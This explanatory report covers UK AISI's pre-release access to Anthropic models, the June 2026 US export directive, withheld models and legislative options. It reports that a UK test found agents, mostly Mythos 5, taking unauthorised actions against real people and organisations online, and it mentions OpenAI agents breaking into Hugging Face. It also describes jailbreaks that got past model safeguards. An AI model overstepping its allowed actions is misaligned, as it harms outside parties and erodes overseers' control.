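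India does not appear to have signed a comparable agreement, even though it has many Claude users and hosted the summit where the South Korean talks began. When Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in February 2026, it announced several Indian partnerships. The government's part in them was a data server from the statistics ministry and did not include an agreement on safety or testing.

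## Can foreign governments test Anthropic's models before release?

Britain can usually test Anthropic's models before release, as long as Anthropic agrees and the US government doesn't object. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested several Claude models before release between 2024 and mid-2026, but Anthropic released at least one in September 2026 without UK AISI testing it first. Anthropic is not known to have promised early access in its agreements with Japan, Australia or South Korea, and has said that its agreement with Singapore doesn't include it.

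### How British testing works

UK AISI began testing Anthropic's models before Britain had an MOU with the company. It tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, then tested an upgraded version with its American counterpart before that version came out in October. Their joint evaluation covered biology, cyber-attacks, software development and the model's safeguards. In most cases the testers could get past the safeguards with publicly known techniques, called jailbreaks.

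Anthropic runs filters alongside its strongest models to block dangerous requests. Unlike ordinary customers, UK AISI can have these filters switched off as a trusted tester, according to its *Incident Report*. It can then measure what a model could do for an attacker who got past the filters. It also tests the filters themselves. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the institute, the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards.

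All of this testing depends on the companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

The institute's evaluation of Mythos in April 2026 shows why the British government values the access. Anthropic had just given a preview of the model to a small group of partners. UK AISI found that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). That month, the government also warned businesses in an open letter, Kendall and Jarvis's *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only rare experts could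 find before.

Compiling a full list of the models that UK AISI has tested is difficult. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from Anthropic and three other companies. Kanishka Narayan, the responsible minister, replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. But in June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

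### The June directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export control directive, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models. It was the first export control to target specific AI models, Chow reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

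Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Most of what is known about the US government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. It later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead mentions a jailbreak that a well-known figure published on X on 10 June. Both the report and the published jailbreak may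 have contributed to the order.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that less capable models, including some of its competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities. If the government recalled models for flaws like this, the company argued, no developer could release anything new. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. The comparison with other models rests on Anthropic's own tests, and the company stood to benefit from the result. However, it reported that researchers at the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

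Access returned in stages, and Americans came first:

- On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. There were more than 100 of them, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which Lutnick confirmed on X, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).
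- On 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the US government over which international members of Glasswing could regain access, which explains the uncertainty in South Korea. There doesn't seem to be a public date for when UK AISI regained access, but it was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July.

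The directive made no exception for allied governments or governments with an MOU. As written, it covered British officials who had helped test Fable 5 weeks earlier.

Anthropic also made new commitments to the US government as the dispute ended. It promised designated government partners expanded pre-release access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators, provide computing power for their research, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. These promises appear in a company announcement and their legal force is unclear, but they are much firmer than anything in the published MOUs with Britain and Australia, neither of which promises access to an unreleased model.

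### What privileged access revealed in July

In late July, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one of its cyber tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. UK AISI is investigating, an outside review is planned, and Anthropic is doing its own analysis, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

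The institute had switched off the developers' filters for this test, which an ordinary customer couldn't have done. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access, and it accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened. The test took place more than six weeks after Mythos 5 came out, so it is better evidence for the value of deep access in general than for the value of testing before release. Nobody appears to have publicly reported the same behaviour in earlier tests.

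### The models withheld in September

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

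The institute could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer once it was public. But the model's safeguards would have hidden much of what the institute wanted to measure.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also said it was "because they're American companies", and described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model.

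Much of this story depends on unnamed officials. One, a British official, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. On the record, Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access abroad as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, also acknowledged on the record that the institute did not have the model.

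It is therefore unclear how far the decision was Anthropic's own. The first reports said the company had "declined" to submit Mythos 5.1, which sounds like a free choice, but Anthropic's announcement suggests that it was waiting for American approval. Nobody has said publicly whether the White House made its request before 1 September. A request lacks the force of June's directive, so Anthropic could probably have refused. But it had lost its two best models for more than two weeks that summer, so it would have had good reason to avoid another confrontation.

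The American argument for going first has some merit. If a new model can find serious flaws in US government systems, officials will want to fix them before more people have the model. But this justifies only a short delay, and UK AISI is part of a close ally's government and had handled such models before. The delay could also prevent UK AISI from testing a model before release at all, if the company releases it while UK AISI is still waiting.

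*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that British officials feared only the US government would end up reviewing the most advanced models. The MOU did little to address this concern because it gives the institute no right to see new models.

Anthropic may have withheld a second model from UK AISI that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. The evidence is weaker than for Mythos 5.1 because it comes from Politico's account of the White House request, which neither company had confirmed when the article appeared.

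### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its ban, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The newspaper credited Narayan's lobbying. The next day, Narayan confirmed that UK AISI would continue to test the most powerful models before release, and said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

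Narayan said he wanted Britain to be one of the hardest countries to attack using AI. Two government pilot projects had already used advanced models to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots, and he set up a task force to protect government systems. Early testing would help by showing officials what attackers might soon be able to do.

He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but he didn't promise that this would last. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

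Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But the government's announcement came nearly six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, and it isn't clear that the institute ever received that model.

The first releases after the new understanding were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, includes an assessment of Mythos 5.2 by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It is unclear whether UK AISI tested either model before release. The government's statement of 3 December that the institute tests leading models before release is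 encouraging, but too general to confirm that it tested these two.

| Model | Release | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June and October 2024 | Yes, both versions |
| Mythos preview | April 2026 | Probably; evaluated that month |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Yes, according to Anthropic and a UK minister |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Probably; the minister said only "Mythos" |
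| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not; unconfirmed |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Unclear |

### Would legal powers help?

The September episode strengthened the case for putting British testing into law. Chi Onwurah, the technology committee's chair, had already written to ministers on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements, in a letter published by UK Parliament. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted her question. By late October the institute was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026).

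The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office require access to the most capable models, evaluate them and demand documents about them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Office reportedly struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Timing may be part of the reason, since Anthropic unveiled the model in April, before the European Commission could impose fines under the AI Act. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market and doesn't require companies to submit each one for government testing before release. A company that gives a model only to selected American organisations could argue that the model isn't on the EU market.

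A British law modelled on the Act would therefore have been of limited use in September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only in the United States. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, which would give Anthropic a commercial reason to cooperate. But if the US government banned the company from sharing a model with foreigners, as it did in June, a British legal right to test it would conflict with American law. Anthropic would almost certainly obey the American law or keep the model out of Britain.

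Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that UK AISI rely less on early access, support British companies that check AI systems, and do more research on subjects such as verification and tracing what AI agents do. These changes would make the institute useful even when a company or the White House denies it access, but they can't replace examining a dangerous model before it is released.

### What evaluators may publish

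A government that tests a model has to decide how much to tell the public. Publishing results lets outsiders check a company's safety claims and warns businesses about new threats, but too much detail could help attackers or expose trade secrets. Britain's MOU with Anthropic sets no rules for publishing results, so any such rules are probably in private testing agreements.

Because access is voluntary, UK AISI has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it depends on. Its record suggests that this hasn't stopped it from disclosing problems. The institute disclosed the July incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, and said how many of the actions came from Mythos 5. It also published a technical report and admitted that its own monitoring had been inadequate. These disclosures are a good sign, but an incident involving outsiders would have been hard to keep quiet, so they are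 limited evidence of how freely the institute can publish an ordinary evaluation that reflects badly on Claude.

The American system has drawn more criticism for secrecy. In September, Ruberry reported growing concern about the lack of transparency around the Trump administration's AI security framework. If American officials review a model first and publish little, foreign governments still waiting for access have to rely mostly on what Anthropic chooses to tell them.
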